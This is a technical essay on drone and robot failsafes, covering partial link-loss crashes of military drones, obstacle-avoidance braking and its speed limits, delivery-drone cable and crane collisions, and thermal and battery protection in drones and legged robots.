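It is clear who has control after a complete link loss, but it may not be after a partial one. The crew may see live pictures from an aircraft that no longer receives their commands, or send commands to an aircraft they cannot see. The ground workstation may also fail while the radio still works.

An RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large jet-powered surveillance drone, took off from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota on 5 August 2021 on a planned 23-hour flight. One crew flew the mission, and another was responsible for launch and recovery. Nearly 14 hours into the flight, at 06:16 on 6 August, the mission crew's workstation locked up. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* describes what followed.

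The aircraft was at 54,000 ft when it started back on a preprogrammed route. An earlier override had put it 19,000 ft above the original plan, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance*. The mission pilot needed to cut the ground station's connection before the initial approach fix, the point where the approach begins, but did not, so the aircraft did not begin the route's descent. Presumably the earlier override stayed in force for as long as the connection did.

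The aircraft was now too high to land, and its software began a missed approach, a programmed route for going around and trying again. The mission pilot finally cut the connection as the aircraft descended on this route past the final approach fix, where the last part of the approach begins. A second pilot and an instructor then connected from the launch and recovery station, with orders to salvage the flight and continue the mission.

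The second pilot was slow to configure the workstation, which delayed control further, and then sent an altitude override instead of a new route. The aircraft stayed on its missed-approach route but reached the final approach fix about 4,000 ft too high. Neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed. They also didn't know that after passing this point a second time, the aircraft would try to land unless they gave it a new route. The aircraft could not descend fast enough, overshot the base and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles north of the runway at 07:27, 71 minutes after the lockup. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft, which was valued at about $64 million.

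The president of the accident board attributed the crash to the second pilot's choice of commands and to the instructor's failure to correct it. The mission pilot's delay in cutting the connection and the workstation lockup also contributed significantly. The board did not establish what froze the workstation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, the mission pilot had requested several detailed status reports within a minute, and the log shows that the lockup occurred at the same time. No documented procedure warned the crew against requesting so many reports so quickly.

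CHIRP's *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*, from a British aviation safety reporting programme, concludes that the pilots did not understand the control logic and were increasingly unable to keep up with what the aircraft was doing. It calls for a very high level of training in such logic for future civilian pilots who fly beyond visual line of sight. Training would have helped, but the logic also deserves attention. The aircraft went around when it was too high on its first approach, but tried to land when it was too high on the second, because the manufacturer had not provided for another go-around.

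Global Hawk crews can also commit the aircraft to landing. Molinari, in *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, an undated briefing by an Air Force pilot, describes a "must land" command that blocks an automatic go-around. It is sensible to limit repeated attempts, because an aircraft that nobody can command cannot circle for ever, but the designer also has to decide what happens when the final attempt cannot succeed. Molinari lists a holding orbit that the crew could select, so the aircraft in this accident may have been technically able to wait for a new route, and a connected crew was available to send one.

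### A take-off that continued without its pilot

The MQ-9A Reaper is a propeller-driven military drone with an uplink for commands and a downlink for pictures and status data. On 13 June 2021, one was taking off from a base in US Central Command's area of responsibility when its crew lost the downlink. The US Air Force's special operations command reports that the pilot had been correcting a pull to the left just before the downlink failed. The pull then continued uncorrected.

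The software was designed to continue a take-off without the pilot if the aircraft was moving faster than 50 knots and detected no uplink. Both conditions were met, so the aircraft kept going. It rolled off the left side of the runway, hit a sign and caught fire. The loss was about $18 million.

The board president blamed the crew for failing to coordinate the take-off with the powering-up of a nearby aircraft, which interfered with the downlink. AFSOC's account does not explain why the aircraft also stopped detecting the uplink. Continuing a fast take-off can be safer than leaving an aircraft to roll along a runway with nobody steering. But a speed threshold does not account for direction, and this aircraft was already veering when the software took over.

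### A landing undone when the link came back

Another MQ-9A did get airborne after a link loss, but it crashed after its pilot regained control. On 22 August 2023, it was landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. The pilot had intended to use the automatic landing system but landed manually because the aircraft was too high on the approach. The uplink failed three seconds after touchdown.

The aircraft then started what the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* calls high-speed lost-link logic. This routine is meant to move a fast aircraft away from the ground, people and buildings, and then regain the link. It set the engine to full power for a go-around, while the pilot's throttle lever stayed at ground idle, the correct position for the landing just completed.

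| Time (UTC) | Event | Pilot's lever | Power setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | Aircraft touches down | Ground idle | Ground idle |
| 02:02:14 | Uplink fails and go-around begins | Ground idle | Full |
| 02:02:23 | Aircraft lifts off | Ground idle | Full |
| 02:02:29 | Uplink returns | Ground idle | Ground idle |
| 02:02:33 | Aircraft reaches its peak height and stalls | Ground idle | Ground idle |
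| 02:02:40 | Pilot selects full power and pitches steeply up | Full | Full |
| 02:02:44 | Aircraft hits the runway | Full | Full |

A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, so pitching up steeply made the stall worse. The aircraft veered off the runway after the impact, and a light box cut off its left wingtip. The crash injured nobody, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million.

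A loud beep, a red warning and a camera view that switched to infrared all indicated to the crew that the uplink was down. They recognised that the aircraft was going around but not that the lost-link logic was responsible. Launch and recovery crews standardly prepare for the link's return either by moving the throttle to match the engine or by switching off the ground data terminal, the antenna system that connects the control station to the aircraft. Switching it off leaves the aircraft on autopilot. The cockpit transcript shows that the pilot knew about this option.

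The board president found two causes, the loss of uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure. The poor condition of the datalink and the crew's handling of the warning and the stall contributed. A damaged antenna cable had forced the crew to use an antenna arrangement poorly suited to landing, and the ground terminal had alignment and cable problems. The manufacturer could not determine how the uplink came back.

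The board did not name the handover logic as a cause, but the crash depended on it. The aircraft was climbing until control returned to a lever that had been in the wrong position for 15 seconds. The procedure required the pilot to move that lever while it had no effect, in case it suddenly started working again. If the landing had been automatic, as the pilot first intended, the lever would not have regained control of the engine when the uplink was restored.

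A longer timeout could have prevented the go-around, but only by leaving the aircraft rolling at landing speed with nobody able to steer or brake. The software could have avoided that problem by keeping control until the lever roughly matched the engine setting or the pilot deliberately accepted control, much as ArduPilot's long failsafe continues until the pilot changes mode. This would add a step for a pilot who is ready to fly and needs control immediately.

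## Limiting steering commands to avoid a collision

A drone may not carry out every command, even when the control link is working. If the pilot steers towards a wall, the software can brake, steer around the wall, or obey and only give a warning. Braking and rerouting override the pilot, but usually only in the direction of the obstacle. The pilot can still back away, so the intervention is narrower than an automatic return or the protective stop of an industrial robot.

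### Braking, steering around and warning

On DJI's Matrice 4, the pilot can choose between settings called Brake and Avoid. With Avoid, the software plans the drone's path from both the pilot's stick commands and the surroundings. If the light fades and part of the vision system stops working, the drone brakes and hovers instead of steering around obstacles. The pilot then has to centre the stick before flying on.

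The same drone only warns its pilot about crewed aircraft and does not avoid them automatically. Its AirSense receiver picks up position broadcasts from suitably equipped aircraft within 10 km. At the highest risk level, the controller vibrates and the app instructs the pilot to climb or descend immediately.

The pilot can switch obstacle sensing off for manual flight, but it stays on during an automatic return or landing. This makes sense because a pilot who switches it off to fly through a tight space is presumably watching the drone closely, while an automatic return may start when nobody is watching. It can still be confusing, because a drone that passed close to a branch on the way out may stop for the same branch on the way back.

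Sport mode, in which the drone flies fastest and needs the most room to stop, also disables obstacle sensing. A Matrice 4 pilot who selected Sport mode to make progress against a headwind, as in the case described earlier, would lose this protection.

PX4's *Collision Prevention* describes a feature that works mainly by braking. The software divides the drone's surroundings into 72 sectors, each holding either a recent distance measurement or a marker for missing data. When the pilot commands a movement, it checks all the sectors on that side and limits the drone's speed so that the drone can stop at a minimum distance from obstacles set by the user. It can also turn the commanded direction slightly if a neighbouring direction is clearer, and PX4 found 30 degrees to be a good limit for this turn. A smaller limit can make the drone seem stuck near obstacles, while a larger one may let it slide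 off in a direction the pilot did not command.

In ArduPilot's *Simple Object Avoidance*, the flight mode determines whether the pilot can override avoidance. In altitude hold, the software adds a lean away from the obstacle to the pilot's input, but a determined pilot can overpower it and fly into the obstacle. In Loiter mode, the drone either stops or slides along the obstacle, and on a head-on approach it stops even if the pilot keeps pushing the stick forward. The drone can also back away from an approaching object, so it may move without any command. ArduPilot advises reserving a transmitter switch for turning avoidance off in flight, in case a sensor glitch triggers it.

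### The speed that a sensor allows

Braking only works if the drone can stop within the distance at which its sensors detect the obstacle. The drone first covers some distance before the brakes take effect, and then more while it slows down:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

PX4 gives v²/2a as the nominal stopping distance for a multicopter, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, and recommends allowing extra for a tailwind, position errors and the time that braking takes to build up. Part of the response delay, t, comes from the sensor, up to 0.2 s for a vision system outside the flight controller. The rest is the drone's lag in following a new speed command, typically 0.1 to 0.5 s.

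Suppose a drone brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s. At 12 m/s it travels 3.6 m during the delay and 24 m while braking, 27.6 m in all. If its sensors detect obstacles at 20 m, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is the solution of

0.3v + v²/6 = 20

which is about 10 m/s.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed if detection comes at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.7 m | Stops in time |
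| 10 m/s | 19.7 m | Stops in time |
| 12 m/s | 27.6 m | 6.8 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 42 m | 11.5 m/s |

The drone should also stop some distance short of the obstacle. Setting a minimum distance of 3 m lowers the speed limit to about 9 m/s. PX4 measures this distance from the sensor, not the propeller tips, so the drone itself takes up part of the 3 m.

PX4 applies such a limit automatically. A pilot who pushes the stick fully forward, expecting 12 m/s, may therefore get only 10 m/s over an empty field, because the sensors cannot confirm that the field is empty far enough ahead. Braking from 12 m/s takes 24 m even with no delay, so a faster response would not solve the problem. The drone would need either sensors that reach 28 m or braking of about 4.4 m/s², and either figure would have to be higher to keep its 3 m margin.

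PX4 suggests that users who need high speed consider disabling collision prevention when they don't need it. The pilot then has to watch for obstacles. If the pilot takes a second to react, the drone needs 36 m to stop from 12 m/s, and judging 36 m from the ground is difficult when the drone is several hundred metres away. Similarly, a pilot can push the stick to speed up a Matrice 4's return, but above what DJI calls the effective sensing speed, the drone can no longer steer around obstacles.

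### Missed obstacles and false ones

The speed limit of 10 m/s assumes that the sensors detect everything at 20 m. If they detect a thin branch only at 5 m, the same drone has to fly slower than 4.7 m/s to stop before hitting it.

DJI warns that the Matrice 4's vision system cannot accurately identify power lines, tower cranes and other structures made of frames and cables. DJI also lists glass, water, plain walls and repeating tiles as unsuitable surfaces. Camera systems generally estimate distance by matching features between images. A plain wall has few features to match, identical tiles have too many possible matches, and a window mostly shows whatever is behind it.

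The cameras cannot detect visual features in the dark. DJI advises extra caution with the Avoid setting below 300 lux, roughly the brightness of an ordinary office. If the Matrice 4 loses its control link more than 50 m from home and it is too dark for the cameras, it first flies backwards for 50 m along the route it came by, which it has already flown once without hitting anything.

Accident records don't always show whether a sensor missed the obstacle or wasn't working. A Mavic 3 hit a tree in Lewisham, London, in March 2025, although its pilot told the AAIB that the obstacle sensors were supposed to be active. In August 2025, a drone taking off to help with an emergency at Sheerness, in Kent, struck a telegraph cable and then a member of the public, who needed hospital treatment for a hand injury. The AAIB summary of the Sheerness accident does not mention obstacle sensing.

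Settings can also leave a pilot unprotected. In an older forum thread, *PX4 Vision*, a user could not get collision prevention to work because it did not yet support the default version of Position mode, which was acceleration-based. The fix was to select a different version. According to PX4's current documentation, collision prevention now requires the acceleration-based version, so a pilot who follows the old advice could have no protection.

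Software that keeps a drone a minimum distance from obstacles can block a gap the drone would fit through. Suppose a pilot wants to fly between two buildings 3 m apart with the minimum distance set to 2 m. The software will stop the drone because even in the middle of the gap it would be only 1.5 m from each wall. Reducing the minimum to 1 m lets the drone through. But if the propellers extend 0.5 m beyond the sensors, their tips can then come as close as 0.5 m to any wall, and a gust could push them into it.

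Detection involves a similar trade-off. Waiting for several consistent readings before braking can reduce false alarms, but a drone flying at 12 m/s travels another 1.2 m for every 0.1 s of delay. Software that braked on the first faint reading would detect more wires but also stop the drone for insects, rain and glare. Downward sensors can also err. CHIRP's *Vision Systems* attributes a survey drone's drop into the Thames to these sensors, though the AAIB had not determined the cause.

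By default, PX4's collision prevention blocks movement in any direction that no sensor covers, so a drone with only a forward sensor cannot fly backwards. A user can lift this restriction, but if one of several sensors then fails, the drone can fly freely into the area that sensor covered. With the restriction in place, losing all range data for half a second stops all horizontal movement, and the pilot has to change flight mode or disable collision prevention to move again.

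Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error at once, which adjusting a threshold usually can't. DJI (2025) lists a rotating lidar and a top-mounted lidar alongside the cameras on its larger Matrice 400. A lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works in the dark and doesn't need a textured surface. Glass and very thin wires can still be hard for it to detect.

### The Elmbridge mapping flight

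On 26 November 2024, a Mavic 3 Enterprise was flying an automated mapping route at Elmbridge in Surrey when it began to behave erratically. According to the AAIB, it did not respond to the pilot's return-to-home command and was guided to a field, where it came down.

According to CHIRP's *Highways England Report*, however, CHIRP's advisers thought the flight log seemed to suggest that the drone hit something in the air after the pilot pressed the return button. They discussed a cable between two pylons, which the drone might have hit while climbing to its return height. The pilot would have found it hard to judge from a distance whether the drone would clear the cable.

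If they are right, the drone may have obeyed the command and only appeared not to because of the collision. That would not explain the erratic behaviour that led the pilot to press the button, unless the pilot misremembered the order of events. The AAIB did not investigate further and published the account with a warning that it might not be accurate. The log makes a collision plausible but does not show what the drone hit.

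Either way, obstacle sensing would have been a weak safeguard against a cable. CHIRP recommends measuring the height of nearby power lines above the take-off point before a mapping flight and staying well clear of them. DJI advises Matrice 4 operators to use the preset return, with a return height above every obstacle, where there are lines the drone cannot fly around. This does not protect a drone that starts its climb beneath a line, as happened at Kettering.

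### Delivery drones and cables

Delivery drones have no pilot steering them, so their avoidance systems have to deal with obstacles that a person might have spotted. Amazon's MK30, which has been involved in several recent accidents, is designed to make a "safe contingent landing" when it meets an unexpected obstacle or other air traffic. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and scans the surroundings for a clear place to land, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

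On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. According to the factual account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area from rooftops at 06:58 and found no obstacles. The building contractor's crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The crane reached about 197 ft, and the planned route was at about 200 ft.

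The first drone flew east at a steady height of about 200 ft until its data stopped, 150 ft short of the crane's location. The account describes no braking, detour or contingent landing before the impact. It also gives no finding on whether the sensors detected the crane.

The second drone took off at 09:56, seven minutes after the first collision, and followed much the same route. NTSB Reports shows it dropping from about 200 ft to 60 ft in its last four seconds of data, which ended 160 ft beyond the crane. This looks more like a fall after the impact than an attempt to avoid it. Better obstacle sensing might have saved both drones, but automatically halting launches after the first was lost would have saved the second without any need to detect the crane. Amazon planned to resume flights two days later with extra visual inspections, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries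 Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

An avoidance system can steer a drone into one obstacle while avoiding another. In February 2025, Amazon was testing the contingent landing of its MK30 drone at Pendleton, Oregon. Staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as intended, but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Descending is a good response to traffic overhead only if the space below is clear.

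Cables caused two later accidents. In one, in November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it lifted off in Waco, Texas. The failsafe did not prevent the collision, but it limited the consequences: the drone made a contingency landing with only minor damage.

On 20 November 2026, another Amazon drone struck a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller as it climbed away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It came down on a neighbour's roof and became tangled in power lines, but nobody was hurt. Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that federal regulators had opened an investigation. They have not yet explained why the drone did not avoid the cable.

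These accidents show that cables near houses remain a hazard even for a drone built to detect obstacles. They cannot be used to estimate how often avoidance works, because a drone that stops in front of a cable and flies around it rarely ends up in an accident report. Keeping the climb and descent away from known cables would probably help more than adjusting the braking.

### Avoiding other aircraft

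A drone has to react to a helicopter from much farther away than to a wall, because the helicopter may be approaching at 50 m/s. PX4's *Detect and Avoid* describes a system that uses position reports broadcast by other aircraft. The system can assign a conflict one of four levels, and the user chooses the response to each level.

| Level | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Critical | Within 153 m horizontally and 30 m vertically |
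| High | Within 610 m horizontally and 76 m vertically |
| Medium | Within the critical distances, enlarged according to both aircraft's speeds |
| Low | Within the high-level distances, enlarged in the same way |

The enlargement is each aircraft's speed multiplied by a time the user sets. If this time is 20 s for the medium level, with the drone flying at 10 m/s and a helicopter at 50 m/s, the horizontal distance grows from 153 m to about 1,350 m. If the two fly straight at each other at the same height, the medium alert comes 20 s before the critical one.

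The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are to do nothing, warn, hold position, return home, land or terminate the flight. PX4 changes the flight mode only if the conflict level has risen and the new response is more severe than what the drone is already doing. A drone that is returning home can be made to land, but not to hold position. After a hold, the drone does not resume its mission automatically once the other aircraft has gone.

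PX4 deliberately ranks manual flight alongside landing, so it warns a pilot who is flying by hand but does not take over unless the user has chosen flight termination. This makes sense because none of the available responses calculates a path away from the other aircraft. Holding position leaves the drone where it is, and a return may begin with a climb towards the traffic. Landing takes the drone below most crewed aircraft, but a descent from 100 m at 2 m/s takes 50 s, much longer than the 20 s of warning in the example. A pilot who can see the helicopter may do better by moving sideways.

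The system also relies on broadcasts from other aircraft, so it cannot detect a glider that broadcasts nothing. If a report lacks a speed, PX4 normally treats the other aircraft as stationary, which considerably shortens the warning time. PX4 does not repeat a command while the highest conflict level stays the same, even if a different aircraft becomes the nearest threat.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

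The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point at which it could pull up in time, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot.

Its designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to not impede the pilot and to avoid a collision. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The pilot can also override a recovery. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

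Unlike the fighter system, a drone's obstacle braking limits the pilot's speed well before a collision is certain, so it interferes much more often. This is easier to justify for a drone, because slowing down has little downside for a multicopter and its pilot may have a poor view of the obstacle. The fighter system can wait until the last moment because hills do not move and its map already contains them. A stored map would not have contained the crane at Tolleson, because the crane had been standing for only about two hours.

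## Limiting or cutting power to protect motors and batteries

Some failsafes protect a motor, its electronics or the battery by reducing the available power (derating) or shutting it off. Shutting off power usually protects the component better, but a drone needs power to stay in the air and a legged robot needs it to stand.

### What overheats

A motor's windings are coils of insulated copper wire. They heat up in proportion to the square of the current, so 50 per cent more current produces 125 per cent more heat. Too much heat damages the insulation, and the coil can then short-circuit.

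A motor can overheat without turning, because holding a joint still against a load also takes current. In *How to handle S15 error*, a post on a robot-arm maker's forum, Hyun reported that an arm nobody had used for about a month had lost its strength and fallen after a motor overheated. According to the reply, the arm had been holding a pose that put a large torque on its third joint.

The motor controller, which switches the battery's current into the windings, heats up too. DayStar Robotics' *Faults*, a fault table for a legged robot, has separate codes for an overheated joint motor, its controller and the transistors that do the switching. The advice for all three is to switch the robot off and let it rest for at least 20 minutes.

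Batteries can also overheat, and cold limits them by slowing their chemistry. According to the AAIB, DJI added a safeguard to the Matrice 200 series in December 2018 to ensure that the batteries were above 16 °C before take-off. Cold batteries therefore delay the pilot while the drone is still safely on the ground.

A shut-off is also harmless on a machine that is stable without power. Roborock's *Error Code E12* describes a robot mower that stops when a wheel motor overheats, stays where it is on the lawn until the motor has cooled, and then resumes mowing.

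### Tripping and capping

Suppose a motor winding has a resistance of 0.1 ohm and settles 1.5°C above the surrounding temperature for every watt of heat. The insulation can withstand a rise of 90°C. The winding's time constant is 200 seconds, so it completes about 63 per cent of any temperature change in that time.

steady rise = current² × 0.1 ohm × 1.5 K/W

At a steady 20 A, the winding produces 40 W of heat and settles at a rise of 60 K. If the current then steps up to 30 A, it produces 90 W and heads for a rise of 135 K. After t seconds at 30 A,

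rise = 135 − 75 × e^(−t/200)

which reaches the 90 K limit after about 102 s.

A shut-off that trips at this point leaves the motor with no torque. The winding takes 81 s to cool back to 60 K, and if the motor then returns to 30 A, the shut-off trips again after 102 s. A cap instead lowers the current to about 24.5 A, which produces 60 W of heat and holds the winding at 90 K.

| | Trip at 90 K, restart at 60 K | Cap on reaching 90 K |
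|---|---|---|
| First 102 s | 30 A | 30 A |
| Next 81 s | No current | 24.5 A |
| Afterwards | The cycle repeats | 24.5 A |
| Average current after the first 102 s | 16.7 A | 24.5 A |

The cap avoids the interruptions and delivers more current on average. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the capped motor can still produce 82 per cent of the torque it would produce at 30 A. The only effect on a wheeled robot may be that it climbs a ramp more slowly.

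A drone that hovers at 20 A and uses 30 A only to climb quickly would also manage with the cap. But a drone so heavily loaded that it needs 30 A to hover would sink, because 82 per cent of the torque gives roughly 82 per cent of the thrust. Ignoring air resistance, it would hit the ground from 50 m at about 13 m/s, compared with 31 m/s if the motors stopped. Neither remedy is good enough here. The drone should start to land before the winding reaches its limit, and 102 s is plenty of time, since a descent from 50 m at 2 m/s takes 25 s.

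A simple timer would be a poor trigger because the same winding, starting cold, would take 220 s to reach the limit at 30 A. The controller therefore needs either a temperature sensor or a running estimate of the heat already in the winding.

These figures treat resistance as constant, which is optimistic. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39 per cent per kelvin, the value that Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) use in their model of a four-legged robot in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. If the winding's resistance is 0.1 ohm at 25 °C and the air is also at 25 °C, a current of 20 A eventually heats the winding by about 79 K instead of 60 K. After the step to 30 A, the winding then reaches its limit in about 24 s instead of 102 s. The cap has to come down to about 21 A, because 24.5 A would eventually heat the winding by 139 K. A designer who calculates a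 cap from the resistance of a cold motor could therefore burn out the motor.

### Legged robots that stop when one joint gets hot

The Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot, shuts down when any of its twelve joint motors reaches about 86 °C, according to Ségas and colleagues. A standard Go2 walking at 1 m/s with no load in a 27 °C room lasted about two hours and still had charge left when it stopped.

The wheeled version can stop much sooner. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) drove one outdoors with the manufacturer's controller, and thermal protection stopped it after 36 minutes on one run and 26 on another. Unitree has not disclosed the temperature threshold, but the researchers estimate from experience that it is about 85 °C. An operator planning a long route may have to find the limit by driving the robot until it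 stops.

After shutting down, the robot may be unable to walk for some time. Lasca, in *[Unitree Go1] Thermal shutdown*, described an older model that shut down on the way back from a walk while carrying up to 2 kg. After each shutdown, it could not stand until it had been off for 15 to 30 minutes.

Losing power while standing can also damage a legged robot. Unitree instructs operators in a manual to lay the robot down before a long standby, because it might otherwise switch off on low power and fall. The DayStar Robotics robot lies down by itself when its battery drops below 10 per cent and then cannot stand up. This is better because lying down under control takes power, so the robot has to begin while it still has some.

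Capping torque is less attractive for a walking robot than for the motor in the worked example. Ségas and colleagues note that earlier researchers mostly used such limits on fixed or slow machines, where a cap does not endanger balance. A robot that slips may need a burst of high torque to catch itself. A short burst does little harm through heating, because 10 W of extra heat warms one of the Go2's motors by only about half a degree in 20 s, although it would warm the motor by about 20 degrees if sustained. Limiting the average load over several minutes therefore makes more sense than limiting the momentary peak.

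Another approach is to spread the load so that the protection never triggers. Matsuzawa and colleagues found that the Go2-W's hips gradually spread outwards as it rolled, so the hip motors worked harder and harder. Those motors also sit inside the body, where they probably cool poorly. The researchers trained a gait that periodically lifts the feet so the hips can return to their normal position.

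This gait cut the average squared torque, a rough measure of heating, to about 0.4 times its previous value in the hip motors, which are the ones that overheat. The total across all the joints rose by about 15 per cent. In a test at about 28 °C, the manufacturer's controller let the hottest motor reach 84 °C and shut the robot down after 34 minutes. With the new gait, the temperature levelled off at around 60 °C, and the robot was still going after 51 minutes.

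Ségas and colleagues went further and calculated the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. During training, they penalised gaits according to the highest of these temperatures. Carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, a robot with their comparison controller overheated after 19 minutes. With the new controller, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and the hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the threshold. It also drew 142 W instead of 244 W. The room was 4 °C warmer during the new controller's test, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

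A controller that manages heat can also interfere with the operator's commands. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) describes one that can turn the robot off its commanded heading when a motor is heating up quickly. At high temperatures, it kept the rate of overheating below 10 per cent, against 70 per cent for another heat-aware controller. But the rate of drifting off course rose sharply, to about 70 per cent on stairs and 45 per cent on slopes. On a staircase with an open side, drifting off course could do more damage than an overheated motor.

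Being too cautious also limits what a robot can do. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a robot carrying 3 kg stopped after 7 minutes because a knee motor got too hot, but walked for more than 26 minutes with a heat-aware controller. According to Ségas and colleagues, that controller tends to choose conservative postures even when the motors are cool, which makes the robot worse on slopes and stairs.

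Cooling avoids these compromises. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors, though Ségas and colleagues say liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power consumption.

### Four motors stopped over Jersey

On 20 December 2017, a DJI Matrice 210 took off near St Helier, in Jersey, on a training flight. Its display showed 31 minutes of flight remaining. The pilot began descending to land when it showed 12 minutes. At a height of 84 m he noticed a low-voltage warning, and all four motors stopped.

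The warning cleared after about a second and the motors restarted, according to the AAIB. The pilot tried to apply full power, but the drone hit a field at "considerable speed", still level.

The main controller had measured 23.4 V, below the 26.3 V of a full battery but enough to keep flying. One of the two batteries had reported a steady 22.6 V and a steady high current throughout the flight, while the other's voltage fell from 25.5 V to 23.3 V. DJI could not explain the odd readings, but it knew of a firmware fault that could make the system ignore the real battery level and cut power to the motors. It released a fix within weeks.

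A battery supplying a high current should not hold exactly the same voltage for a whole flight, so software that checked for frozen readings might have flagged the fault long before the motors stopped.

It is unclear why the restart came too late. A drone that falls freely for one second drops about 5 m and reaches about 10 m/s. With 79 m left, it would need to slow at only 0.6 m/s² to stop before the ground, which a multicopter at full thrust can easily do. The interruption may have lasted longer than the pilot remembered, or the motors may not have regained full thrust. Either way, a brief power cut that would barely affect a mower left the drone unable to fly.

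Even if the battery had been low, cutting the power at 84 m would have been the wrong response. Draining the battery might have damaged its cells, but the fall damaged the landing gear, two arms, two propellers, the camera mount and the battery case. A discharge cut-off should act only once the drone has landed, as on the later Matrice 4.

Switching off one hot motor on a four-motor drone would not be much safer, because the other three cannot keep the drone level in normal flight. Between January and March 2019, seven more Matrice 210s fell in the UK for technical reasons, and some of these falls involved failed motors or motor controllers. The AAIB considers avoiding flight over people the best protection against such falls, and says a parachute could be used instead or as well.

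### A hidden speed limit at Poole

AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) uses flight logs to reconstruct how a police Matrice 210 drifted away and hit a house. The drone was derating, or limiting its power, at the time. Its pilot also selected Sport mode and lost the automatic return.

The drone took off in Poole, Dorset, on 19 November 2020 and headed downwind towards a target 500 m away. The forecast wind at 400 ft was 24 mph, just below the drone's limit of 27 mph. Twenty-four seconds into the flight, one of its two batteries disconnected, probably because nobody had pushed it fully into place. The drone's total charge fell from 97 to 48 per cent, which triggered a limit on how far it could tilt.

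A multicopter flies forwards by tilting, so the tilt limit also reduced its top speed. DJI told the AAIB that the limit was for flight safety, but could not provide the angle, the resulting speed or the battery level that triggers it. Based on the logs, the limit appears to have been about 15° instead of the usual 25°.

Limiting a drone's tilt reduces both the thrust it needs and its top speed. By a rough calculation, a drone needs about 10 per cent more thrust to hold its height at a 25° tilt than to hover, and about 4 per cent more at 15°. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so a drone that reaches 35.8 mph at 25°, as the manual states, would reach about 27 mph at 15°. The logs fit this estimate. At one point the drone was leaning 13° into a 33 mph wind and drifting backwards at 7 mph, so its speed through the air was about 26 mph.

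The limit therefore reduced the drone's speed by about a quarter to save about 6 per cent of its thrust. That might be a reasonable way to keep a drone flying on one battery on a calm day, but the wind over Poole was mostly between 25 and 35 mph.

| Time after take-off | Height | Distance from pilot | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:24 | 266 ft | Not given | Battery disconnects |
| 6:37 | 393 ft | 552 m | Drone is drifting downwind at 7 mph |
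| 7:00 | 393 ft | 633 m | Return-to-home starts but makes no progress |
| 8:28 | 232 ft | 806 m | Control link fails |
| 10:05 | 297 ft | Not given | Automatic landing begins, with 23% in the working battery |
| 11:17 | 3 ft | Not given | Descent ends and motors stop |

The force's emergency procedure suggested using Sport mode in a strong wind to give the drone "extra motor power". Sport mode only raises the normal tilt limit from 25° to 30°, and the 15° limit still applied, so the pilot gained no speed and cancelled the return. He had expected a top speed of 51 mph, but with two cameras fitted, the drone could reach only about 40 mph in Sport mode even with both batteries working.

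After the link failed, the drone kept drifting until its automatic landing began. It came to rest on a first-floor balcony of the house it hit. Nobody was hurt, but the AAIB said the propellers could have seriously injured anyone there.

The crew had no way of knowing about the limit, because the manual did not mention it and the app did not display the total charge that triggered it. The app showed the two batteries separately, with the disconnected one frozen at 97 per cent. The pilot also missed an instruction to land, partly because of the way the app presented its warnings.

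According to the AAIB, the drone would not have drifted away if it could have reached 38 mph, the top speed on DJI's website. At 35.8 mph, the top speed in the manual, it would have made progress some of the time. Removing the limit once the return had started might have been too late. Against a 30 mph wind, a drone flying at 35.8 mph gains only 2.6 m/s, so it would need about four minutes to cover 633 m. The automatic landing began after three minutes, and flying faster would have drained the battery sooner.

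It would have been better to land soon after the battery disconnected, while the drone was still nearby. Flying lower might also have helped later, since wind is usually weaker nearer the ground. The drone was drifting at 3 mph when it lost its link at 232 ft, less than half its earlier speed at 393 ft, although the wind may have eased.

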